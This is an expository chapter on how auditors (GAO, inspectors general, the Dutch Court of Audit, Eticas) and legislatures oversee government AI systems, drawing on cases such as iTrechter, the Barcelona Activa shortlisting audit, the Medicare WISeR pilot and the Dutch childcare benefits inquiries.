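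OPM's standard is demanding if agencies take it seriously. The Dutch probation officers would have failed it, because their software did not show how much each answer counted, so they could not evaluate the logic. Meeting the standard also takes staff time that some agencies may not have. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources.

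This was one official's opinion, not a department finding, and he was talking about AI agents in general rather than decisions on benefits or jobs. He also wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only where an agency had strong risk management. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans in the loop.

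Still, a shortage of reviewers can turn a tool that supports a decision into one that effectively makes it. In the earlier example, the fraud tool flags 1,160 of 10,000 claims. If an investigator needs half an hour to read a file properly, checking them all takes 580 hours, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work. If budget cuts leave only 100 hours, each file gets about five minutes, enough to agree with the tool but not to reach an independent view. The tool's ranking would then be the main basis for the decision, even though the software had not changed. The Chief AI Officer should reconsider a tool's label when the agency cuts the staff whose review justified it.

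## How auditors and inspectors examine a working system

Agencies mostly choose their own risk labels and describe their own safeguards, so someone outside the agency needs to compare both with what staff do. National auditors and inspectors general can do this, and a deployed system gives them evidence that no test before launch can provide. For example, if an agency has ranked benefit claims by fraud risk for two years, an auditor can check how many of the flagged claimants turned out to be honest. This works only if the agency kept the records and the auditor can get them.

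### Finding a system to audit

Many audits begin with a request. Two members of the House of Representatives asked GAO to examine AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. A Senate report on the 2025 defence bill called for an audit of how the Department of Defense carries out its responsible AI policy. The Netherlands Court of Audit has examined government algorithms for several years as part of its wider work on how ministries perform.

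Auditors need a list of systems to choose from. For its 2026 audit of AI purchases, GAO worked from public inventories, news reports and a classified list at the Department of Defense. In one case, an agency's leaders suggested a system that was not in the public inventory. Auditors are unlikely to pick a system that nobody lists or mentions.

GAO therefore checked the IRS's list of AI tools. Its staff looked for empty fields and inconsistent dates, then read other documents and interviewed officials to find tools the list had left out. They found several missing tools, supplied under contract, that help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the tool would benefit the agency. The IRS had also added some entries very late. In November 2022, it began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it did not list the tool until June 2025.

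The same audit shows that auditors can see much more than the public can. In December 2024, the public inventory listed 49 AI uses at the IRS, while the agency's internal list had 107. The difference does not prove wrongdoing, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research.

### What auditors can demand

GAO's power over agencies comes from section 716 of title 31 of the US Code. Agencies must give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information it requires about their activities, and must let GAO staff inspect their records. If an agency refuses, the Comptroller General can make a written request, which the agency has 20 days to answer. If the agency still withholds the records, the Comptroller General can file a report with the president and Congress, and can sue 20 days after that. Exceptions include activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.

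An inspector general has a similar right to the agency's own records under section 406 of title 5, and can also subpoena documents and electronic data from people outside the government. GAO can subpoena a private company only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see. If the agency with the claims tool had signed a weak contract, its inspector general could still subpoena the vendor's test results, though the vendor could challenge the subpoena in court. GAO would first have to check whether the contract entitled it to see them.

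Section 4706 of title 41, for civilian agencies, and section 3841 of title 10, for Defense, put GAO's rights into many of those contracts. When an agency awards a contract by negotiation, GAO may generally examine records of the contractor and its subcontractors that directly pertain to the contract, and interview their employees about it. Small purchases are exempt.

Commercial contracts give auditors less access. When agencies signed the contracts in GAO's purchasing sample, the Federal Acquisition Regulation usually left its full audit clause (52.215-2) out of commercial purchases. A paragraph in another clause (52.212-5) let GAO examine the contractor's "directly pertinent records" until three years after final payment. It did not mention interviews or oblige the company to create records that it would not normally keep. If a vendor had never tested its fraud model on older claimants,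 GAO could not use this paragraph to require the test.

It is also uncertain whether a model's training records are "directly pertinent" to a contract that the vendor won after training the model. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court refused GAO access to a drug company's records of research and other costs that it had not charged to its government contracts. Although the case was about money rather than software, an AI vendor could make a similar argument about developing a model that it also sells to other customers.

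Section 4022 of title 10 requires Defense prototype agreements, which fall outside procurement law, to let GAO examine the company's records if payments exceed $5 million. A senior contracting official can waive this requirement in the public interest after notifying Congress and GAO. The requirement also does not apply to a company that made no other agreement allowing government audits in the previous year. Companies that do not normally work with the government are the most likely to qualify for this exemption, and Defense uses prototype agreements partly to attract them.

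Auditors without legal powers need permission to examine a system. *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, by Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) of the auditing organisation Eticas, describes how Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records. Amnesty did not get access and published its method instead. A court can sometimes order access that officials would rather not give. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged the city's facial recognition system, which the city could lawfully use only to find fugitives. Experts examined the system on a court's orders and found that its users had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

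### Checking governance and data

Once they have access, auditors need a standard to measure the system against. GAO uses its own AI accountability framework, which has four parts: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For the claims tool, auditors would ask what the agency wants from the tool and who is responsible for it. They would trace where the training records came from and check whether those records resemble current claims. They would compare the tool's performance with the agency's goals, then find out whether anyone monitors it and can decide to change or stop it. The national auditors of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have written a joint guide to auditing machine learning that covers similar topics, with more detail on how developers build and test a model.

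GAO applied 11 practices from its framework to software that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to detect personal information in its cybersecurity work. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reproduces the results. DHS had fully carried out four practices and partly carried out five. It had not carried out the other two, which were documenting the sources of the data behind the tool and assessing whether the data were reliable. An auditor can find gaps like these without running the software, and the gaps make any accuracy figure for the tool hard to interpret.

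GAO's audit of responsible AI at the Defense Department relied on a questionnaire. In the summer of 2025, its staff asked ten parts of the department, such as the Army and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

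Respondents can make their own work look better than it is, so these answers probably don't exaggerate the problems. The ten cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the problems are among at least 378 AI uses at Defense. They also can't show whether a particular system works, since a well-monitored system may still perform badly and an unmonitored one may be fine for now.

The audit found clearer evidence about the people meant to help. The office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64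 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

The standard also changed during the audit. GAO notes that a new Defense Department strategy from January 2026 described responsible AI as including the use of models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. When a department can redefine "responsible", auditors need to report what staff do as well as whether it complies with the policy.

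National auditors sometimes examine how well a whole government has prepared for AI. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the organisation of Europe's supreme audit institutions, compares 12 countries. Israel's national auditor coordinated the work, and EUROSAI members agreed on nine topics and more than 92 questions, on matters such as strategy, budgets, security and staff. All the countries had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines on using AI. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. The comparison can help a parliament see where its government is behind, but it is little help in judging whether a particular system treats people fairly, because the auditors did not set out to test individual systems.

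### Testing whether the system works

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) looked much more closely at one police system, iTrechter ("i-funnel"), in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026). iTrechter searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. The police write a profile of the behaviour they are looking for, and the software reports a "hit" when a vehicle fits it. Officers then decide whether to follow up, but a single hit is not enough for them to use their police powers.

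The auditors studied how one highway team used iTrechter and checked whether the police had limited 48 risks, ranging from the model and its data to privacy and computer security. The police controlled most of the main risks well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them and corrects mistakes quickly.

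The auditors also found that the police had never carried out the legally required data protection assessment for iTrechter, and that their procedure for approving profiles did not address indirect discrimination. The software is so outdated that it could fail permanently, though the police have been planning its replacement for five years.

The police also did not track what the hits led to, so the Algemene Rekenkamer could not establish how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those produced a useful result. Suppose iTrechter reports 1,000 vehicles, and officers stop 100 of them and find evidence of crime in 20. If the police record all of this, an auditor can work out that 20% of the stops succeeded. But the auditor would still know little about the other 900 vehicles, and the 20% would partly reflect the officers' skill in choosing which hits to pursue. To measure the software's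 contribution, the police would have to check a random sample of hits, or compare stops prompted by hits with stops that officers make without the software. Random stops would affect innocent drivers, so the second method may be more acceptable.

An audit like this can show that an agency runs a system carefully, but an agency can control nearly all of the 48 risks without knowing whether the system helps. When an agency has no record of results, auditors can still test the calculations. Dutch inspectors found the swapped formulas in OxRec by comparing its code with the published model, without knowing who had reoffended.

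### Comparing outcomes between groups

An auditor with several years of individual records can also check whether a system treats groups differently. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports such an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff use the commercial platform TalentClue to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The auditor, Eticas, obtained about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking one candidate to one vacancy.

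The audit's main measure is the disparate impact ratio:

disparate impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the reference group

A ratio of 1 means that both groups are equally likely to be selected. In US practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, but EU and Spanish law set no such threshold.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. There was no such gap for part-time jobs or those paying less than €15,000, so an auditor who looked only at the overall figures would have missed the gap in full-time and higher-paid jobs.

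The hiring figures are probably the weakest part of the evidence, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect employers' decisions. The shortlisting figures are stronger, but the records do not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so differences in those could explain some of the gap. The platform or the staff could also contribute, and Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that the data can't separate these causes. The records also contain nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the local workforce. The agency may fail to reach older people, or somebody may have removed them from the dataset.

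TalentClue's vendor did not tell the auditors or Barcelona Activa how the platform matches and ranks candidates, how much weight it gives each factor, or whether the vendor had tested it for fairness. Without this information, the auditors could not determine whether the software ranked women lower for some jobs.

The agency's incomplete records added to the problem of the vendor's secrecy. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record which filters or search terms they used, which candidates each search excluded, or why staff left people off a shortlist. It could have recorded its own search terms and reasons without knowing anything about the vendor's algorithm. An auditor could then have rerun the searches with and without the filters to see which candidates the filters excluded. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies log these decisions and require vendors,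 before deployment, to provide enough information for an independent audit.

The results also varied by year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap even if women's relative chances stayed the same. But their relative chances seem to have improved too, for unknown reasons. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, these figures imply that the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87.

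### How old the findings are

The Barcelona audit came out in 2026, almost four years after its last record. National audits take less time, but usually about two years:

| Audit | Work began | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on AI purchases | October 2024 | April 2026 | 18 |
| EUROSAI on 12 countries | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 |
| GAO on the IRS | April 2024 | March 2026 | 23 |
| GAO on responsible AI at Defense | September 2024 | October 2026 | 25 |

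Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives the starting date for the Defense audit. Agencies and their rules can change considerably in two years. The IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Defense moved its AI office under a different senior official. OMB replaced the government's rules on buying AI about six months into GAO's study of purchases.

That study covered contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. When GAO published its findings, the oldest was 91 months old and the newest was 14. By then agencies had retired three of the 13 systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs had abandoned the suicide-prevention tool SoKat 21 months before the audit began, and officials reported in February 2026 that FEMA had retired its damage-assessment and planning tools.

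For the oldest contract, 73 of the 91 months passed before the auditors started. If GAO had finished in half the time, it would have cut the total delay by only about 10%, so an earlier start would have helped far more. This is the most extreme case in the sample, and a contract's date is not the date the agency began using the system. The audit was also meant to help agencies with future purchases, so its lessons remain useful even for tools that no longer exist.

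Auditors have good reasons to take their time. They need enough evidence to defend their conclusions, and they let agencies correct mistakes in a draft. But they can warn an agency before they publish. The Dutch inspectors told the probation service about their first findings seven months before their report came out.

Some audit reports are never published. From 2019 to 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children, which scored 3.9 million of them. The auditors concluded that in practice the system mostly detected poverty. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it was never released. Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings only in 2026, without naming the country. They also found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast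 Asia over ten years. National auditors normally publish their reports, which makes it harder for a government to hide an embarrassing result.

### Why recommendations do not bind

GAO and inspectors general can only make recommendations, because neither has the authority to run an agency's programmes. Section 720 of title 31 requires the head of an agency to write to Congress within 180 days about what the agency has done in response to GAO's recommendations, but an agency that has done nothing can comply by explaining why.

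Agencies often agree with a recommendation long before they act on it. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to plan for the AI skills it lacks. Defense agreed by email to address the staffing of its responsible AI office, but officials there had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, as EconoTimes reported. In its evaluations, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers agree to act, and "closed" only when it has verified that they did.

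Some recommendations lead to changes. In a 2022 report, GAO asked Defense to improve its AI strategy. The department issued a new one in November 2023 and explained in March 2024 how it would review the strategy every year, which satisfied GAO. GAO also recommended that the department define and identify its AI workforce. Defense promised new guidance in August 2024, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open. Writing a strategy is easier than finding out who works on AI across a department of that size, so the difference may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the department's willingness.

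Auditors could act faster if they had the power to switch off a system, but they would then share responsibility for the results. If GAO stopped the claims tool and fraud rose, it would have to audit the effects of its own decision. Relying on publicity and pressure from Congress is slower, but it leaves auditors free to criticise whoever made the decision. In October 2026, for example, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department of Defense to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

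### Continuous auditing

Checking a system continuously can reduce the delay. The claims agency could calculate every month how precise its tool is and whether it flags some groups more than others. Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous evaluation, partly because the gap in Barcelona changed so much in five years that audits in 2017 and 2022 would have given very different impressions of the same service.

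Frequent checks bring a statistical problem. Suppose the agency compares ten groups every month and investigates any difference that would arise by chance only 5% of the time. Even if the tool treats everyone equally, the agency should expect:

10 groups × 12 months × 0.05 = 6 false alarms per year

Staff who investigate six false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. The agency can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence or waiting for a second bad month, but it will then take longer to notice a real problem.

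The other difficulty is independence. An auditor who chooses the measures, watches the results and tells staff when to act becomes part of the agency's management. US government auditing standards bar outside auditors from running an agency's ongoing monitoring and then auditing the same controls, because they would be judging their own work. Private auditors also have a financial interest. Eticas sells audits, so it could benefit if governments adopted its founder's proposal, although her evidence for regular checks is good.

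Galdón-Clavell would make the agency responsible for continuous evaluation, with help from independent specialists, and would also keep formal audits. This seems the best division of work because the agency already has the data and can act on a warning the same day. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but in hiring, the organisations that use the system hold much of the necessary data.

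AI may also help auditors work faster. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) describes plans to use AI to find patterns in data that its staff previously missed. GAO rates its progress as early or still developing and does not expect AI to replace site visits and first-hand evidence.

An outside auditor can add to the agency's monitoring without taking it over. For the claims tool, the auditor could arrive unannounced once or twice a year and check its own random sample of unflagged claims. If it finds much more fraud than expected from the agency's monthly figures, the monitoring has missed something.

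## What legislatures can demand, and when

Auditors can only recommend changes to a government's AI systems, but a legislature can order them. It can refuse to pay for a system, rewrite the law that the system applies, or make officials explain it under oath. It can do any of this before a system starts, but members often hear about a system only after something has gone wrong, and the stronger tools need a majority. The table lists the main tools roughly in order of force, mostly as the US Congress and the Dutch House of Representatives use them.

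| Tool | Who starts it | What it yields | How long it takes | Before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or written question | Any member | A written answer, if the government replies | About three weeks in the Netherlands; no limit in the US | Yes, if the member knows of the plan |
| Hearing | A committee, in the US usually its chair | Testimony, with follow-up questions | Weeks to months | Yes |
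| Audit request | A committee or member | Findings and recommendations | 18 to 25 months in recent GAO audits | Rarely, because of the delay |
| Subpoena | In the US, a committee or its chair | Documents and sworn testimony | Weeks, or years if the recipient refuses | Yes |
| Reporting duty | A law | The same information every year | Yearly, once the law has passed | Only if agencies must report plans |
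| Condition on spending | Both chambers | A ban, or a delay until the agency meets a condition | Up to a year or more | Yes, if the budget passes in time |
| Statute | Both chambers | Rules that bind every agency | Months to many years | Yes, for systems that start later |
| Full inquiry | A vote of one chamber | Sworn testimony, documents and a public account | Six months to several years | In theory, but most follow a scandal |

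### Written questions about OxRec

On 13 February 2026, the day after the inspectors published their report on OxRec, a Dutch House member from the party 50PLUS sent the government 12 questions about it. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, answered them 19 days later, on 4 March (the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (2026)). That day she also answered 20 questions that a member from another party, JA21, had sent on 16 February (the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (2026)). Dutch ministers can't easily ignore such questions, because the constitution requires them to give members the information they ask for unless that would harm the interests of the state.

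In the most useful answer, Van Bruggen wrote that the inspectors had told both the probation service and the ministry about their first findings in mid-2025 and had delivered the final report in December. The ministry had therefore known about the problem for roughly seven months before the public did. Neither member had asked why the ministry did not tell parliament sooner.

Struijs, the member from 50PLUS, asked how many violent offenders had got out early because of the errors. Van Bruggen answered this together with four other questions and gave no number. She repeated the inspectors' error rates and the ministry's point that nobody can reconstruct what officers would otherwise have advised. When Struijs asked whether she would investigate the consequences, she replied only that the service's improvement programme could not establish them. But if the service has kept officers' answers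 to OxRec's 13 questions, somebody could recalculate real people's scores. This would replace the inspectors' simulation with a count of the people who got a wrong category, though it would not show what the officers would have advised.

Coenradie, the member from JA21, asked whether there were known cases of people demonstrably punished too harshly because of an algorithm. The answer was no, which is weak reassurance if nobody can trace the effect of the errors. Many of her other questions invited Van Bruggen to agree with an opinion, for example that ignoring income and neighbourhood could make the estimates less realistic. Van Bruggen agreed that this was a risk. Such an answer may help a party in a debate, but it reveals little about the software.

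Parliament had already received a reassuring answer about OxRec in 2020, when the swapped formulas had been in use for two years. A minister can only pass on what an agency knows, and the service did not know about the swap. A member could have learned more by asking who had compared the software with the published formulas, and when. The answer would probably have been that nobody had. Members could ask this about any system before it is used, without understanding its formulas.

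Van Bruggen promised parliament an update in autumn 2026, which would include the effects on safety of any changes to the algorithms.

### Hearings, subpoenas and regular reports

In a hearing, members can respond to a vague answer straight away. In the British House of Commons, the Public Accounts Committee routinely holds hearings on public spending, where it questions senior officials about reports by the National Audit Office, the UK's supreme audit institution. By custom, the committee's chair comes from the opposition. The government normally replies to the committee's recommendations within two months but does not have to accept them.

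The committee's March 2025 report, *Use of AI in Government*, found that 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated in 2024, which makes it harder to get good data for AI, and that about half of the advertised digital and data jobs went unfilled that year. By January 2025, the public register of algorithmic tools had only 33 entries. The committee also found no systematic way to gather lessons from pilots, a problem GAO later found among American buyers.

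This was fairly early for oversight. In the National Audit Office's 2023 survey of 87 public bodies, 37% were using AI, usually for one or two purposes, and many more were planning or testing it. The committee could therefore influence many systems before they were in use. But it examined how well the government had prepared, so a department could follow all its advice and still buy a tool that didn't work.

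If officials or companies won't cooperate, a committee of the US Congress can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Enforcing one against the government can take years. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021. An AI vendor would have a weaker case for refusing than a president's lawyer, and would probably want to avoid a public fight with Congress.

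Members also need to know which systems to ask about, and regular reports can help. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made the federal AI inventories a legal requirement for five years, so the requirement will end around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The inventories include planned uses, which gives Congress a chance to ask about a system before an agency starts using it. But an agency that updates its inventory once a year can plan a system and put it into use between updates.

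### Withholding money from WISeR

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, has rarely required them to get approval before treating a patient. WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a six-year pilot that introduces prior approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose six companies to review doctors' requests with the help of AI. Doctors may treat a patient without requesting approval, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

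CMS announced the pilot in a notice of 1 July 2025, about six months before it began. Critics could object without seeing the software, because the notice explained how CMS would pay the companies. Each receives a share of the money Medicare saves by not paying for unnecessary or uncovered treatment, so a company can earn more by refusing more requests.

CMS also included safeguards. A clinician has to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, 2026). Medicare has waste to reduce, too. The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) cites an estimate that the program spent $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022.

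Letters from Congress achieved little. In July 2025, 42 House members asked CMS to halt the plan, and CMS responded with a list of frequently asked questions, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Eighteen Democratic senators wrote in September, and CMS had still not answered them in May 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026). The committee's document argues for repeal, but its claim that CMS had not replied is easy to check.

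The House Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, then tried to stop the pilot. On 9 September 2025, 114 days before the planned launch, it unanimously adopted an amendment to ban CMS from carrying out WISeR or anything similar. The Republican chairman of the responsible subcommittee spoke in favour, according to a letter by Frankel, DelBene and Pocan (2026), three House Democrats who wanted the ban kept in the final budget.

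A committee's amendment has no force until the whole bill becomes law. WISeR took effect on 15 January 2026, after technical problems delayed it by two weeks. The president signed the year's health spending act on 3 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. The act did not contain the committee's ban, which would have come 19 days too late to prevent the launch even if Congress had kept it.

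Opponents had also introduced a separate bill, the *Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act* (2025). Congress Docket lists its referral to House committees on 2 December 2025 and no later action.

### A rule that Congress never received

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Congress then has a limited time to reject a rule through a faster procedure that senators can't filibuster. The health department, which includes CMS, never sent the WISeR notice to Congress. Four senators asked GAO in December 2025 whether it should have. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), almost four months after the pilot began.

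The department argued that the notice was only guidance, but GAO had already rejected that argument in a 2012 case about welfare. GAO concluded that the notice was a rule because it created new requirements for doctors and could affect whether Medicare paid their claims. GAO's opinion did not suspend the pilot, but it allowed Democrats to use the faster procedure. On 16 July the Senate defeated their attempt 46 to 50, along party lines, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Even if both chambers had passed the repeal, it would have needed the signature of the president, whose own administration ran the programme, or enough votes to override his veto.

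If the department had sent Congress the notice in July 2025, members could have debated and voted before any company reviewed a request, though the result might well have been the same.

This procedure could give Congress early warning of some other AI programmes, though probably not of most purchases. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency buys its fraud tool for its own investigators, without changing what claimants have to do. It could argue that this is an internal procedure, which the act exempts unless it substantially affects outsiders. It might not publish a notice for GAO to examine.

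### What came out after the launch

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that had also objected to GSA's contract clause, sued CMS for records about WISeR in March 2026. By September it had about 1,000 pages, which it says document widespread delays and denials of care (Cohen, 2026, in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). More records came out in October, including a February letter in which CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The company was supposed to decide within three days. In Ohio, the online portal for requests was due to open on 5 January but was still not working on 5 February, when an extension ran out.

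Hanson points out that the letters don't establish whether patients lost treatment they needed. The letters also show CMS supervising the companies by demanding corrections and threatening to withhold payment. Evidence about patients is thinner. In Washington State, a hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks to be approved. In Texas, the company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician reviewed the refusals, according to *Washington Post* figures cited by the Medicare Policy Initiative. The Texas figures cover only a short period.

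Congress could not have read about these backlogs in 2025, but it knew how the companies would be paid. On 9 June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted a second time to ban WISeR funding, again unanimously, according to LeadingAge's *House Appropriations Committee Votes to End WISeR Model* (2026). The committee wrote that any such proposal should face "robust congressional oversight", according to *House committee votes to block funding for WISeR prior authorization pilot*, from the news site Becker's. Later that month Democrats asked CMS for more data, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*.

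That spending bill stalled too, and Congress passed a temporary budget that left WISeR running. The temporary budget expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could still contain the ban. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

A complete ban prevents anyone from learning through a pilot whether such reviews reduce waste. Congress could instead have withheld the money until CMS published its payment formula and set limits on delays and wrongful denials. This would have addressed some of the objections and still let the pilot go ahead. But like a ban, this would have depended on Congress passing its budget before January.

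### A bill on buying AI

A statute can require early review of every risky system that agencies buy, while a spending ban deals with one programme at a time. On 11 June 2024, Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, proposed such a statute, the PREPARED for AI Act. According to MeriTalk, it would have required agencies to classify the risks of their AI uses and address them before buying or deploying the technology. Contracts would have had to cover data ownership, civil rights, privacy and the reporting of harmful incidents. Government Executive (2024) reported that it would have been the first law to set such rules for government purchases of AI. Agencies would also have had to keep testing systems after deployment.

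A Senate committee approved an amended version of the *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) on 31 July 2024, but the bill did not reach the list of measures awaiting a vote until 16 December. Its record on Congress Docket shows no vote by the full Senate, and it died when that Congress ended in early January 2025. Both sponsors are leaving the Senate in January 2027, so other senators would need to promote a new version.

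Much of what the act proposed is now in OMB's memoranda. A law would be harder to undo, because a new administration can replace a memorandum without asking Congress, as happened in 2025. That also makes a law harder to correct. If the act had written the 2024 definition of a risky use into law, for example, agencies that thought the definition was too broad would have had to persuade Congress to change it.

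GSA issued the main new rule on buying AI in 2026. Robles (2026) reported in July, in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, that contractors could comment on the draft until 3 August. The clause took effect in October, about seven months after the first version. The Senate had roughly seven months to vote on PREPARED.

Members of the current Congress have introduced narrower bills. According to Congress Docket's *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), a bill from May 2026 would make agencies use the AI risk management framework of NIST, the standards agency, and was still in the House science committee in June. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists a bill that would ban agencies from buying AI made by foreign adversaries, and another that would ban them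 from buying language models that do not follow "unbiased AI principles". Neither had moved past introduction by mid-June. Any of these bills that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

### The childcare benefits inquiries

The Dutch House used its strongest powers on the childcare benefits scandal, long after the harm began. The tax authority had accused thousands of parents of fraud, often over small mistakes, and demanded that they repay large sums. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to choose which claims its staff should check, and for years the model took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The harm also came from a harsh law, which officials applied harshly and judges let them apply that way for years.

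Members had been asking written questions since 2017 and often got incomplete answers. In July 2020 the House set up a committee to hold a parliamentary interrogation, a short form of inquiry in which witnesses must appear and testify under oath. The committee held hearings that November and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") on 17 December 2020. The government resigned four weeks later.

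The interrogation took less than six months from the decision to hold it to the report, so a powerful inquiry does not have to be slow. Most of the delay came before it started. In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority wrote a memo saying that the agency had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Parliament did not get the memo until October 2020.

The committee also criticised parliament, because its members had helped to pass and maintain the strict law. Any legislature that investigates a policy it once supported faces this difficulty. The House then held a full inquiry into fraud policy and public services. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), came out in February 2024, more than ten years after the tax authority had started using the model.

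The inquiries came far too late to protect the parents, but the first made later oversight a little easier. In response to it, the government agreed to publish the internal notes behind its letters to parliament. In one of these notes, the justice ministry warned that the errors in OxRec would attract political attention. Members could read that note within weeks, whereas the 2017 memo had taken more than three years to reach them.

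### Secrecy and party loyalty

Trade secrecy is a weaker obstacle for Congress than for the public. The US freedom of information law lets agencies keep companies' trade secrets from the public, but doesn't let them use its exemptions to withhold information from Congress. In practice, the executive branch gives this right to committees acting through their chairs and treats other members much like the public. A senator in the minority may therefore learn more from a campaign group's lawsuit than from a letter to the agency. That seems to have happened with WISeR, although the senators had asked CMS to explain its reasons, whereas the Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked for documents.

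Classified systems are harder to examine. Members of Congress can see secret material because of their office, but their staff need security clearances, and nobody may discuss it in public. Outsiders can't warn Congress about a system they have never heard of, so Congress has to rely mostly on its own inspections to oversee the more than 200 AI activities on the Defense Department's classified list.

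Members of the governing party also have a reason not to embarrass their own ministers or president. The Senate vote on WISeR split exactly along party lines, but the House committee twice adopted a ban on the programme without recorded opposition. This may be because an amendment to a large spending bill attracts less attention than a separate vote to repeal one of the president's programmes. The 2026 amendment also passed by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

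Some parliaments give the minority stronger rights. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. Such a rule makes it easier to investigate the government, though opposition parties can also use it to prolong a scandal before an election.

### Technical staff

Legislators have few people who can judge an AI system for them. For *State of the Congress* (2017), the nonprofit Congressional Management Foundation surveyed senior congressional staff. 83% of respondents thought it very important for staff to have the knowledge and skills to support members, but only 15% were very satisfied that they did. The survey is old and asked about knowledge and skills in general, so it can't show how well today's staff understand AI.

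Congress had more help with technical questions from 1972 to 1995, when it ran the Office of Technology Assessment. The office had about 140 staff near the end and published around 750 studies. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans approved its projects. Congress stopped funding it to save money. Zach Graves and Kevin Kosar argued for its return in *Bring in the Nerds* (2018), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They thought Congress had come to depend too much on lobbyists and the executive branch for technical advice. The House voted in 2019 to spend $6 million on reviving the office, but the final budget left the money out.

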